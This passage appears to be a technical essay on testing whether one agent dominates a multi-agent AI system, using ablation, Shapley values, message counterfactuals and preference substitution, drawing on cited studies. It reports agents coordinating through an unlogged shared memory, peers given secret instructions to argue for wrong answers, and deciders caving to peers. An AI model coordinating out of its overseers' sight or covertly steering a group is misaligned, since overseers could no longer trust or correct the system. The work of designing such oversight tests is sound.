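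A better measure of synergy would not help either. The planner's method is a simple case of secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that divides a secret so that only certain combinations of people can recover it. Rauh (2017) shows in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* that all measures satisfying Williams and Beer's basic axioms must classify the information in such a scheme the same way. When the command is split between two agents, all of it is synergy. A planner can also split its command among ten agents so that any nine of them together hold no information about it. Tests on pairs or triples would then find nothing, while *S* would still be 1 bit.

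Rosas and colleagues' first example shows why the log can't establish whether a system is a group agent or has one dominant member. They describe a system of random bits that tends to preserve its parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). No single bit predicts anything, but the current parity predicts the next, and they compare such a feature to something with "a life of its own". With two bits, this system produces records with exactly the same statistics as those of a planner that occasionally reverses its command, so no calculation based only on these records can distinguish the two systems.

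If the log included the planner's command, that command would give one full bit of information about the next decision, and *S* would fall to 0. The measure fails here because the log is incomplete. Rosas and colleagues list the effect of unobserved variables as an open problem for their theory.

### Direction and missing channels

Testers might instead try to trace which agents influence which. A common measure is transfer entropy, the information one agent's past adds about another's present once the second agent's own past is known. *Information Flows?* (2015) describes two series in which the past of *X* provides no information about *Y* on its own, but provides 1 bit once the past of *Y* is known. The transfer entropy from *X* to *Y* is therefore 1 bit, although predicting *Y* requires both series. Transfer entropy can also be positive when *X* affects *Y* only through a third series,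 so a worker that only relays an orchestrator's instructions could look like a source of influence.

Transfer entropy can also miss influence. If two agents always repeat each other's last message, each agent's past messages perfectly predict its next one, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) discusses a case of this kind and concludes that observation alone can't show whether one series influences the other.

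An orchestrator may also influence other agents through a channel that nobody logs. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different halves of a calculation and a storage space. Each agent's prompt described the space as its own workspace, but the two agents shared it with each other and with two more agents. Both agents found the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 in a separately built version. No pair succeeded when each agent had a private store instead. A message log would not have recorded this coordination, because the agents could not send messages.

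Even a complete record of what agents read can mislead a tester. In one of these runs, an agent read a number that another agent had stored, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own answer. A tester who counted every reading as influence would have overestimated the power of the agent that stored the number.

According to *Greater than the parts*, a review of the theory behind *S*, analyses based on prediction and those based on intervention agree when the data include every relevant variable. In a multi-agent AI system, the relevant variables may include the orchestrator's instructions and private reasoning, shared files and any program that combines the agents' outputs. A tester can't confirm from the log alone that it includes them all. In the planner example, the log seems complete because the two recorded bits account for every decision.

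## What removing an agent or its messages shows

A tester who can run a system again can do an ablation, which means removing an agent or its messages and rerunning the same tasks. Removing an agent can reveal its influence even if that influence ran through a channel that nobody logged.

### From one removal to every combination

Ablation needs a score, such as the share of tasks that the system completes. Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the agents in the set *S* are missing, so that *v*(∅) is the score of the full system. The leave-one-out value of agent *i* is:

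*v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅)

A value of −0.3 means that success falls by 30 percentage points without agent *i*.

Redundant agents make this value misleading. Suppose a task needs an orchestrator and at least one of two identical workers. Removing the orchestrator lowers success from 1 to 0, but removing just one worker leaves it at 1 because the other does the job. The leave-one-out values are −1, 0 and 0, which wrongly suggests that the system could do without both workers.

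The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also counts what happens when an agent leaves after others have gone. For a system of *n* agents, it is:

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum covers every set *S* of the other agents, including the empty one, and *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of those sets with the same size as *S*. The formula therefore averages the effect of removing agent *i* over all sets of one size, and then over the sizes. In the example, removing worker 1 has an effect only when the orchestrator is present and worker 2 is missing. The set containing only the orchestrator is one of the two sets of size one, so worker 1's Shapley value is (0 − 1/2 + 0)/3 = −1/6. Worker 2 has the same value, and the orchestrator's is −2/3.

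The extra information is expensive. With six agents, the tester must evaluate up to 64 combinations instead of the seven that leave-one-out requires.

Redundancy can also hide a dictator. If an orchestrator makes every decision, and a deputy with the same preferences takes over whenever the orchestrator is removed, removing either one leaves every decision unchanged. A tester who removed only one agent at a time would find no dominant member.

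### Four ways to change an agent

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed both kinds of value for teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks. The tasks were crafting items in a game based on Minecraft (PlanCraft), doing office work such as scheduling meetings and sending emails (WorkBench), answering research questions from a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and solving programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

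Each team had four or five specialised workers and one of four communication layouts. In the independent layout, the workers did not communicate. In the decentralised layout, they shared their findings with each other. In the centralised layout, an orchestrator assigned subtasks, exchanged messages with each worker and produced the final answer. The hybrid layout kept the orchestrator and added direct links between the workers.

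Lu and colleagues then changed the agents in four ways and measured how concentrated the Shapley values were. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if one agent accounts for the whole effect and 1 if all agents account for equal shares. The table gives the results for PlanCraft.

| Intervention | What changes | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The agent is absent | 0.580 | 0.599 |
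| Imagined removal | A language-model judge estimates the result of an ablation | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Model replacement | The agent runs on GPT-OSS-120B, with the same role, prompt and tools | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Prompt optimisation | The agent gets improved instructions | 0.811 | 0.728 |

Ablation showed that the orchestrator mattered most. It had the most negative Shapley value in every centralised and hybrid system, between −0.16 and −0.34. When Lu and colleagues instead replaced the model behind the orchestrator, the value was only between −0.04 and +0.03. The teams needed some agent in that role, but which of the two models filled it mattered much less.

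The orchestrator's values are firmer evidence of this than the entropies. Entropy depends on how the effects are divided, not on how large they are, so many small effects can look like widely shared importance. The typical effect of replacing a model was less than half that of removing an agent. The contrast in entropy also depends on how importance is calculated. In the centralised layout, Shapley values were more concentrated under ablation than under model replacement on all four benchmarks, but leave-one-out values on PlanCraft were more concentrated under replacement (entropy 0.387) than under ablation (0.534).

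The imagined removals took little compute but were unreliable. On PlanCraft, the judges' predictions disagreed with the real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Neither asking a judge to revise its answer nor taking a vote among several judgments consistently helped. Although the judges often ranked the reduced teams in roughly the right order, a tester can't rely on a model to predict what a group would have decided without its orchestrator.

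Two of the five workers in WorkBench had identical roles and tools, so its results show the effect of redundancy. The correlation between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings of its agents was only 0.50 in the independent layout and 0.10 in the decentralised layout, compared with an average of 0.82 for ablation across all benchmarks and layouts.

These experiments measured task success in teams whose agents were all working towards the same result, so they did not test which agent would prevail in a disagreement. Replacing a dictator with another that has the same aims and similar abilities may hardly change the team's success. The small effect of replacing the orchestrator's model is therefore no evidence that the orchestrator lacked control.

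The choice of score can also change which agents look important. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues examined, replacing the model behind the specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning by 6 percentage points. The ranking of agents nearly reversed between the two scores.

### Why a vote counter looks essential

Removing the orchestrator halts both the dictator system and the vote-counter system, because in each the orchestrator announces the decision. Removing it therefore shows that the system needs the orchestrator, but not that the orchestrator's preferences determine the decision.

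Trying every combination of agents does not remove the problem. Suppose the score is 1 if the group issues a decision and 0 if it doesn't. In the dictator system, the orchestrator's Shapley value is −1. In the vote-counter system, a decision requires the orchestrator and at least one of the five workers, so the orchestrator's value is −5/6 and each worker's is −1/30, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.40. By this measure, the vote-counter system looks more centralised than Lu and colleagues' PlanCraft teams, although its orchestrator has no vote.

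A worker can be just as indispensable. On LiveCodeBench, only the agent called the Coder could write to the solution file. Its Shapley values were −0.62 and −0.64 in the two layouts without an orchestrator, but the team depended on its access to the file. That dependence doesn't show whose plan the Coder carried out.

Removing workers can be more informative. Suppose an odd number of members vote at random, the tester removes one worker, and the orchestrator counts the remaining votes as usual. The result is a tie exactly when the removed worker's vote was decisive.

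| System | Without the orchestrator | Without one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | No decision | Decision never changes |
| Heavy-vote | No decision | Tie in 12.5% of cases |
| Majority | No decision | Tie in 37.5% of cases |
| Vote-counter | No decision | Tie in 37.5% of cases |

This test still can't distinguish the majority system from the vote-counter system. To do that, the tester would have to remove the orchestrator's vote but leave its other work in place. This is easy if a program records explicit votes, but not if one model reads several reports and writes a decision. Preference substitution avoids this difficulty because it changes an agent's preferences without changing its role.

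Removing all the workers at once can also make a language model that normally counts votes look like a dictator, because it may make the decision itself when it receives no votes.

A tester can also score the direction of the group's decisions instead of their quality. In *DiscernBench* (2026), specialists in policy, hidden harm and oversight advise an agent that gives the final response. Removing the oversight specialist reduced unnecessary escalation from 41.9% to 22.7% with Phi-4, from 23.7% to 20.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 7.5% to 0.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. Removing only the second round of discussion left the Phi-4 rate almost unchanged, at 42.8%. The specialist therefore pushed the team towards escalation even though another agent gave the final response. But removing the specialist doesn't show what the team would have done if the specialist had argued against escalation.

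### Silence and a different message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, analyse a related problem with removing messages. They want to know what a message contributed compared with other messages the same agent might have sent. Removing the message instead compares it with silence, which may put the remaining agents in a situation that never arises in normal operation.

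If an agent never sends an empty message and the next agent always reads its message word for word, no prompt that the next agent receives with the message can also occur without it. Chen and colleagues express this as a total variation distance of 1, where 0 means that two probability distributions are identical. They prove that the bias, the difference between the expected scores in the two situations, is at most this distance multiplied by the range of expected scores across the prompts. More runs would not reduce the bias, because it comes from comparing two different situations and not from chance.

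The bias can also be zero, for instance if no later agent reads the message. To measure the bias, Chen and colleagues gave 150 mathematics questions to a chain of three agents running on the small model Qwen3-4B. The first agent planned a solution, the second worked it out and the third checked it. For each question, they ran the chain four times with each of four different plans, and compared the average success rate with the rate when the plan was missing.

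In 52 cases, the final answer depended strongly on which plan the later agents read, and the four plans led to different success rates. The bias in these cases averaged 20 percentage points ignoring sign, but 2 points with sign included, because positive and negative values largely cancelled out. Some of the 20 points must be noise, since each estimate comes from a limited number of runs. In another 23 cases, the answer also depended strongly on the plan, but all four plans had the same success rate, and the bias was exactly zero in 22 of them. An empty message and a neutral placeholder gave similar results overall.

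Their alternative is to rewind the system to the moment before a message, insert a different message from the same agent, and let the others continue. They tested this on a chain of two agents. Ranking the alternatives using four continuations per message gave a correlation of 0.69 with an independent ranking based on 16 continuations. Two rankings based on 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while a model trained to predict the value of each message had a correlation of only 0.29.

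The method requires a complete record of everything that affects what happens next, so it would fail if there were a hidden planner, as an analysis of the log does. Early messages can be hard to rank in a long chain. At the start of a chain of ten agents, rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.64 in the chain of two. The correlation was low mainly because the opening message made little difference to the final answer.

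Inserting a different message comes closer to testing for a dictator than silencing an agent does. An orchestrator dominates only if giving it a different goal would have changed the group's decision. But Chen and colleagues generated their alternative messages with the same model and instructions, so the messages were different attempts at the same goal. They scored each message by whether the final answer was correct.

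### Blocking messages inside a model

Testers with access to a model's internal workings can leave a message in the prompt but stop the model from using it. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models in *Who Convinced Whom?*. Three copies of one model answered a question separately, then read each other's responses and answered again. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered the question for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses.

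The researchers blocked attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input, between the messages of disagreeing peers and everything that followed them. They measured how far this moved the agent from its peers' answer towards its own earlier one, and compared this with the effect of replacing the messages with neutral filler. Blocking moved the agent 80% as far as the filler did in Qwen3.5-9B, 132% as far in Llama-3.1-8B and 117% as far in Gemma-4-E4B.

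The remaining fifth of the peers' effect in Qwen probably persists because three-quarters of the model's layers carry information forward by a different mechanism, which blocking attention doesn't affect. This is the missing-channel problem again, within a single model. As a control, Batra and colleagues blocked an equally long part of the agent's own earlier response, which increased the peers' effect by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. The reductions therefore came from blocking the peers' messages rather than from blocking text in general.

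They also removed parts of messages. In Qwen, a peer's answer without its reasoning multiplied the odds of that answer, relative to the agent's own, by about 1.8 on average, and the reasoning without the answer multiplied them by about 3.7. The separate effects of the answer and the reasoning added up to less than the effect of the whole message in Llama, and to more in Gemma. Removing one part at a time can therefore give a wrong estimate of how much each part matters, just as removing one agent at a time does when agents are redundant.

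An agent's written explanation is also a poor guide to what persuaded it. Batra and colleagues made agents that were about to change their answers choose before writing any reasoning. In Qwen, 65% of the changes made after reading what peers wrote already appeared in this early choice, compared with 22% in the control condition. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma.

Debate can also make a group act like a single decision-maker when no member is in charge. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control condition. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters each group was equivalent to, based on how often its members were right or wrong together. Three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without debate.

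In the shorter, three-round debates, most groups that moved from a two-to-one split to unanimity adopted the original majority's position. Removing any one agent's vote after such a debate would not change the decision, but removing that agent before the debate might.

### Putting one agent in charge

A tester can also reverse the experiment and give one agent more authority. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, using five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

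Each team had eight coders and a project manager, who divided the work. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for the two other models. A team can therefore choose differently from a single agent running the same model, even when a central agent assigns all the work. This counts against treating every orchestrator as a dictator, although the manager's role and instructions may also have changed what it aimed for.

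In one variation, the manager made one of the coders a safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could edit any file. This raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points across the five models, though it made no difference with Opus 4.1. A group chat raised the share by 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and it did not help with Opus 4.6.

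The other programming task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation but attracted many readers. A lead alone improved the safety score by 1.5 points, which was not significant, while a group chat improved it by 4.3. The most reliable design on both tasks combined a lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. In a separate test with Opus 4.1, teams writing consulting proposals also behaved more ethically when they had an independent ethics lead.

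Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents leave a shared problem to others. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix harm they discovered. Differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting repairs statistically accounted for 76% of the improvement from naming a lead. The researchers randomly assigned the team designs but only observed these behaviours, so the 76% is not a causal estimate. The same behaviours explained little of the gap on the recommender task.

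A theorem by Naumov and Tao (2025) links the absence of diffusion of responsibility to dictatorship, but it does not imply that Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead was a dictator, because it concerns a different kind of diffusion. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao prove that any decision procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", which selects one agent and lets it choose among all the options. They define diffusion by who could have prevented an outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories that kill the fish in a river only if both pollute it. If both do, either could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. Srinivasan and colleagues instead measured whether agents in a team failed to act when they would have acted alone.

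The experiment shows that changing one agent's authority can change what a team produces, even when the number of agents and the underlying model stay the same. The lead may have imposed its own compromise between safety and cost, or it may have done testing and repairs that no other agent had done. The lead could edit every file, so it may well have been able to overrule the other coders, but none of them had a conflicting goal.

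## What changing one agent's preferences shows

When all the agents in a system want the same result, the system's behaviour doesn't show whose wishes would prevail in a conflict. A tester can create a conflict through preference substitution, which means changing what one agent wants while keeping its role, tools and connections the same.

Changing an agent's preferences fits the definition of a dictator better than removing the agent does. A dictator's strict preference becomes the group's in every possible profile, so the tester has to find out what the group would do if that member wanted something else. Preference substitution changes only that member's entry in the profile, while removal leaves the aggregation rule with an input missing, and the system's behaviour may then have little to do with how it normally decides.

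Substitution also avoids two errors that removal can cause. It exposes a dictator even when a deputy shares its preferences, because the dictator stays in place and the deputy never takes over. It also doesn't make a vote counter look essential, because changing the vote counter's preferences has no effect.

### How to change a preference

The simplest way to change the preferences of an agent that runs on a language model is to edit its instructions. In the software example, an orchestrator told to avoid any more downtime today would probably rank rolling back first, while one told to prevent future faults might prefer to rewrite the module. No other agent should see the new instruction, and the tester should confirm that the orchestrator has adopted it. Any edit to a prompt can affect a model's output, so a version with different wording but the same goal is a useful control.

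The timing of the change determines what the test measures. If the orchestrator has its new goal from the start, it may assign different work or argue for a different option, and the other agents may change their minds, so the result includes the effect of any persuasion. If the tester saves the workers' reports and changes the orchestrator's goal just before the final decision, the result shows only how that last step depends on the orchestrator. For an orchestrator that persuades the workers and then counts their votes, changing its goal would affect the outcome in the first version of the test but not in the second.

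### Two tests on the example systems

In a random reversal test, the tester gives every voter a random preference between two options and records the group's decision. The tester then reverses the orchestrator's preference, leaves the others as they were, and runs the system again. The orchestrator's influence is the share of reversals that change the decision, measured over many random sets of preferences.

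An all-against-one test uses a single chosen profile. The orchestrator prefers one option and every worker prefers the other.

| System | Reversing the orchestrator's preference changes the outcome | Orchestrator against all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 100% | Orchestrator wins |
| Heavy-vote | 87.5% | Workers win by 4 votes to 3 |
| Majority | 37.5% | Workers win by 4 votes to 1 |
| Vote-counter | 0% | Workers win by 5 votes to 0 |

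The all-against-one test identifies the dictator system but doesn't distinguish the other three from one another. A tester who used only this test would miss how dominant the orchestrator is in the heavy-vote system, where it loses only when all four workers oppose it.

Random reversals separate all four systems, but they are a slow way to tell a dictator from a near-dictator. If the orchestrator's influence were 0.875, the probability that 23 independent reversals would all change the outcome would be 0.875²³, or about 4.6%. With 22 reversals, it would be 5.3%. Ruling out an influence of 0.875 at the conventional 5% level therefore takes 23 reversals that all change the outcome, and ruling out 0.99 would take 299.

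If the system always gives the same output for the same input, the all-against-one test can show whether the orchestrator is a dictator over a pair of options in two runs, one in each direction. Both are needed because an orchestrator with a veto over releasing software would win when it wanted to hold the release and lose when it wanted to go ahead. If the orchestrator wins both times, and extra support for an option never makes that option lose, then it must also win against every other pattern of worker votes, since each is at least as favourable to it. It is therefore a dictator over this pair of options.

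A tester who reverses agents' preferences at random should also record whether each change in the outcome follows the agent's new preference. In the example of the hidden planner, a program released software if two agents sent different bits and held it back if the bits matched. If the bits are random, both agents have an influence of 1, because reversing either bit always changes the decision. But neither agent is a dictator. If agent 1 sends a 1 whenever it wants a release, it gets one only when agent 2 happens to send a 0.

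The same tests should cover the workers. If the tester changed only the orchestrator's preferences, a group that always followed one worker would look like a vote-counter system.

### When the output changes by itself

Language models' outputs vary between runs, so some outcomes will change even if no agent's preferences do. A tester therefore needs to run the unchanged system several times on each preference profile to get a baseline.

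Counting changed outcomes can miss an effect, even with a baseline. Suppose an unchanged group releases the software in half of its runs, at random. Two unchanged runs then differ half the time. If reversing the orchestrator's preference makes the group release the software every time, an original run and a changed run still differ half the time, so the count is no higher than the baseline. To see the effect, the tester has to compare the rates of release, which are 50% before the change and 100% after it.

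Randomness can also make a dictator hard to detect. If a dictator acts against its own goal in 2% of runs, about one reversal in 25 will fail to change the outcome, and the dictator will have only a 40% chance of passing all 23 reversals. Running the orchestrator alone on the same choices shows how often it acts against its goal without the group's influence.

### One department under four chairs

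*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment close to preference substitution. Seven agents simulated a surgical department and discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. A resident, a radiologist, a neurologist, an anaesthesiologist and a rehabilitation physician reported on each case. A deputy then set out options and objections, the rehabilitation physician replied, and the chair alone decided whether to operate now, order more tests, treat the patient without surgery or postpone the decision.

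The researchers generated the five agents' reports once and replayed them word for word in every run, changing only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. A neutral chair could run the meeting as it saw fit. A consultative chair had to ask colleagues for their opinions and revise its plan if they raised a good objection. An autocratic chair had to decide quickly and reject objections, and an avoidant chair had to magnify risks and seek more evidence. Each chair decided every case three times.

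| Chair | Operate now | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

Under the neutral chair, the first two runs gave different decisions in 40% of cases, although nothing had changed between them. This randomness doesn't explain the effect of the other prompts, because each prompt shifted decisions in only one direction. The autocratic chair chose to operate at once more often than the neutral chair in 13 cases and less often in none. The avoidant chair chose to operate at once less often than the neutral chair in 17 cases and more often in none. The prompts mainly affected timing, since surgery remained the plan in 88% of the avoidant chair's decisions and in all of the other chairs' decisions.

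Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment twice on ten of the cases, once with reworded instructions and once with a different model behind the chair and deputy. The autocratic chair operated at once in 100% of runs with the reworded instructions and 80% with the different model, compared with 50% for the neutral chair in both repeats. The avoidant chair never operated at once. The large effects therefore don't depend on one choice of words or one model, although ten runs per chair in each repeat give only rough percentages.

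These prompts changed how the chair behaved as well as what it wanted. An order to reject objections alters how the group combines its members' views, which preference substitution should leave unchanged. A second version of the prompts came closer to preference substitution because it described only the chair's character and didn't mention treatments, tests or how to run the meeting. With this version, immediate operations rose by 21 percentage points under the autocratic chair and fell by 42 under the avoidant one.

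The first version also shows why a tester should check that an agent has adopted its new goal. The avoidant chair was instructed to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose this in only 2 of 60 runs and usually ordered more tests instead.

The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to the chair's prompt alone. With the first version of the prompts, the deputy facing an autocratic chair had to offer a single option and soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 to 1.0 per run. With the character descriptions, the deputy still raised 3.0 objections per run, and the chair still operated immediately more often, so a quieter deputy probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Changing only the chair's prompt would give a clearer answer.

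The results show that the final decision depends heavily on this pair of agents, but they don't show that the chair is a dictator, because Bai and colleagues never changed the other five agents' reports on a case to see whether the chair would follow. The reports seem to have mattered even to the autocratic chair, which gave inconsistent decisions only in the three cases where the neutral chair had never chosen to operate at once.

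### Why agreement between runs can mislead

The autocratic and avoidant chairs agreed with themselves far more often than the neutral chair did. Most of this difference follows from how often each chair gave the same answer, though a tester might mistake it for a sign of a more coherent group.

If each run drew its decision at random, with decision *k* having a probability *p*ₖ equal to its share of all decisions under a given chair, three runs would agree with probability Σ *p*ₖ³. For the autocratic chair, this is roughly 0.93³ + 0.07³, or 81% using the unrounded shares. The observed 85% is only slightly higher. Runs under the neutral chair agreed less often, but their 50% agreement was twice the rate expected by chance.

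Fleiss' κ corrects for chance by comparing pairs of runs:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the runs agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means that they always agree. By this measure, neither the autocratic nor the avoidant chair was more consistent than the neutral one. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.58 for the neutral chair, and κ becomes unstable when one decision dominates. Bai and colleagues therefore give more weight to the direct comparison with chance. Twenty cases are too few to rule out a moderate change in κ.

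One patient's case shows the difference between agreement and good judgment. He had trouble walking, a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain. The neutral chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation each time and never mentioned the fluid. The patient's real doctors also performed that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse, and a year later they had to drain the fluid.

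Correcting for chance guards against mistaking a fixed habit for consistent judgment of each case, but it can't detect a dictator. A dictator and a majority of equal voters would both produce a high κ if they had firm opinions that vary from case to case.

### Influence without a special role

An agent can also dominate a group that has no chair. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Is the Influencer?* with a naming game, in which agents settle on a shared name for something. The names were meaningless five-letter strings, so there was no right answer for a more capable model to find.

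In each step, two random agents met. The speaker chose a name after reading its memory of recently heard names, and the listener added that name to its own memory. The prompt didn't ask the agents to agree. In the main experiments, 24 agents ran on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. At the start, each agent's memory held 20 copies of the name assigned to its model. The researchers rotated the names among the models so that each model started with each name in turn. This works like preference substitution, with the starting name serving as the model's preference.

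The large model's name won most often in all seven families tested, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's. In a simpler version with two names, twelve agents used a larger model and twelve used a smaller one. The larger model's name won 67% of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When the population mixed three models of nearly equal size from different families, their names won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, which is fairly close to an even split. This was only one combination of models, so it is limited evidence that size explains the results.

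Because many agents shared a model, these results mostly describe the power of a type of agent. But Minegishi and colleagues also ran groups of three agents, one for each Gemma 4 model. The largest model's name won 50% to 72% of those trials, depending on how many names the agents could remember. The agent using that model was therefore well ahead of the other two without having any special role, but it was far from a dictator.

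The proposed explanation is that larger models stick more closely to the majority of what they remember. If a name fills a share *m* of an agent's memory and only two names are in play, the agent uses that name with probability:

*x* = *m* + *w* × *m*(1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1)

The number *w* measures how strongly the model favours the majority name in an agent's memory. With *w* = 0, an agent whose memory is 60% one name uses that name 60% of the time. Minegishi and colleagues estimated *w* at 2.52 for the smallest Gemma 4 model, which raises the figure to 72%, and at 3.44 for the largest, which raises it to 77%. The larger model therefore repeats its original name more consistently while others are still drifting.

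This account is less well supported than the win rates. The researchers estimated *w* from the same runs whose outcomes it is meant to explain, and the method didn't separate the large and medium models in the closed families. They only conjecture that *w* is linked to a general ability to learn from context.

In the naming game, the test's result also depends on when the tester changes an agent's preference. Once all 24 agents use the same name, reversing one agent's choice leaves a majority of 23 to 1. A tester who reversed preferences only at that point would find no influential agent, although giving the large model a different name at the start would often have changed which name the group adopted.

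### When peers sway the final decider

An agent that makes the final decision can also follow the other agents instead of dominating them. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make the final decision on multiple-choice questions after reading the opinions of five peers. Some of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer.

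The table gives the share of correct final answers for one set of questions, about people's race or ethnicity. Each text was intentionally written with too little information to answer the question, so the correct choice was "unknown".

| Final decider | 0 opposing peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 80% | 46% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
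| o4-mini | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

The last column is close to an all-against-one test. GPT-4o answered 98% of these questions correctly alone, but only 24% when all five peers opposed it. These models fell somewhere between a decider that imposes the answer it would have given alone and a strict vote counter. Such a decider would have stayed near 98% throughout. A strict vote counter would have switched to the wrong answer as soon as three of the five peers supported it, but GPT-4o was still right 88% of the time at that point.

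The prompts encouraged some deference by telling the final decider to base its answer on the other agents' responses. These models are also older, and newer ones differed widely in the conference-review experiment by Xie and colleagues, so a tester can't assume every current model would defer.

The length of an opponent's argument mattered as well as the number of opponents. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single opposing peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 81% to 72% on questions about gender where the text contained the answer. An agent's influence on a model that reads arguments therefore can't be worked out by counting votes.

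The accuracy figures don't show whether the final decider was persuaded or merely gave in. If it was persuaded, it might still have been a dictator at the moment of decision. A tester could reuse the peers' saved messages and give the decider a strong reason to want a different answer. If the group's answer followed the new goal even against all five peers, the decider would have had the power to overrule them all along.

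An orchestrator may also choose which agents to consult. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied groups of four subagents from different model families in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. They found that the subagent from the orchestrator's own family received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even share. Replacing the orchestrator's model could therefore change both its judgment and its choice of advisers. Preference substitution keeps the model the same, but a new goal could still lead it to consult different agents.

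### When one utility function fits the whole group

If a group is an agent, its response to changes in its members' preferences should look like the response of a single agent whose own preferences have changed. Jørgensen and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country used a voting rule to set its level of pollution, *q*. A citizen's utility was:

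*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

*Q* is the total pollution of all five countries, and the numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The first term makes pollution by the citizen's own country attractive, for instance because it comes with economic output, and the other two make large amounts unattractive. The researchers then lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or public campaign might.

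The researchers modelled each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². They trained a neural network to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences affected the country's preferences, then tested it on changes it hadn't seen. The baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at its level before the change.

| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
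|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Randomly drawn dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The first rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, chooses the level with the highest total utility for the country's citizens and uses payments so that they do best by reporting their preferences honestly. Adding utilities of this form gives another utility of the same form, so a single-agent model can fit the country exactly. The median rule chooses the level preferred by the citizen in the middle. An exact fit is not guaranteed under this rule, but the single-agent model still predicted well.

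The model failed on the third rule because the dictator changed from one draw to the next, and neither the citizens' preferences nor the changes to them showed whose wishes would count. The result therefore doesn't show that a dictatorship fails the test.

Under a fixed dictator, the same citizen would always decide, so the country's utility would be that citizen's, with *A* = *a*, *B* = *b* and *D* = *d*. This has the form the model requires, so the model could fit the country perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues didn't simulate this case, but the result follows from their equations. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether a country weighs all its citizens' interests or obeys a single citizen.

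The difference lies in which citizens the fitted utility depends on. Suppose a country has 100 identical citizens with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1. How much the country pollutes depends partly on its ratio *A*/*B*. The table shows what happens to this ratio if *a* falls by 0.1 for some or all citizens.

| Whose *a* falls by 0.1 | *A*/*B* under highest total utility | *A*/*B* under a fixed dictator |
|---|---|---|
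| Nobody's | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone's | 4 | 4 |
| Only the dictator's | 4.99 | 4 |
| Only one other citizen's | 4.99 | 5 |

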